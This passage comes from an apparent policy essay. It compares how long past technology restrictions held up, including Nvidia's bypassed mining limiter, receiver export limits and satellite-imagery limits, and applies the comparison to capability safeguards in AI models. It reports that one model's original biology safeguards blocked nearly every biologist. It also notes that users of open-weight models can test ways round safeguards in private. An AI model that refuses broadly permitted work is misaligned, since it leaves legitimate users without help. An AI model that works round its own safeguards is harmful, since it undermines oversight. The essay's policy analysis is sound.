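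Malware disguised as unlocking tools also harmed some of the people who tried to remove the limiter. But the limiter lasted for much of the period when it was useful. TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* noted that Ethereum was about to switch to a system that needed no mining. For about a year, miners had to accept slower cards or use partial workarounds, so Nvidia got some of the delay it wanted even though NiceHash eventually defeated the limiter.

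### What the longer-lasting limits had in common

The receiver limit lasted longest, probably because few honest customers wanted what it withheld and many countries had agreed on it. The limit on images of Israel survived because it was relaxed when foreign products improved. Miners, by contrast, could earn money by removing Nvidia's limiter, and because they owned the cards, they could test as many workarounds as they liked without Nvidia noticing. Three cases are too few to prove a rule, but the encryption rules fit the same pattern, becoming hard to sustain once millions of ordinary people and businesses wanted strong encryption.

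If the pattern holds for AI, a narrow limit on help with making a pathogen more dangerous should last longer than a broad limit on hacking. Few people have a legitimate need to make a pathogen more dangerous, whereas security companies, programmers and criminals can all make money from finding flaws in software. Fable 5's original biology safeguards lacked this advantage because they were so broad that they blocked nearly every biologist. Open-weight models are in the same position as Nvidia's mining cards, because users can experiment on their own copies in private.

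Governments have not yet agreed on a common limit for AI models, as they have for missile technology. China has proposed export controls on AI tools that create malware or find flaws, and the United States briefly restricted two models over similar fears, so both have some reason to want a common limit. Developers could also copy the satellite rules without waiting for an agreement. They could withhold a skill only while no open-weight model offers it, and set a date for the limit to expire unless they find a reason to renew it. Three years was a reasonable period for satellites, but open-weight models are four to seven months behind, so an AI developer would have to review its limits several times a year.
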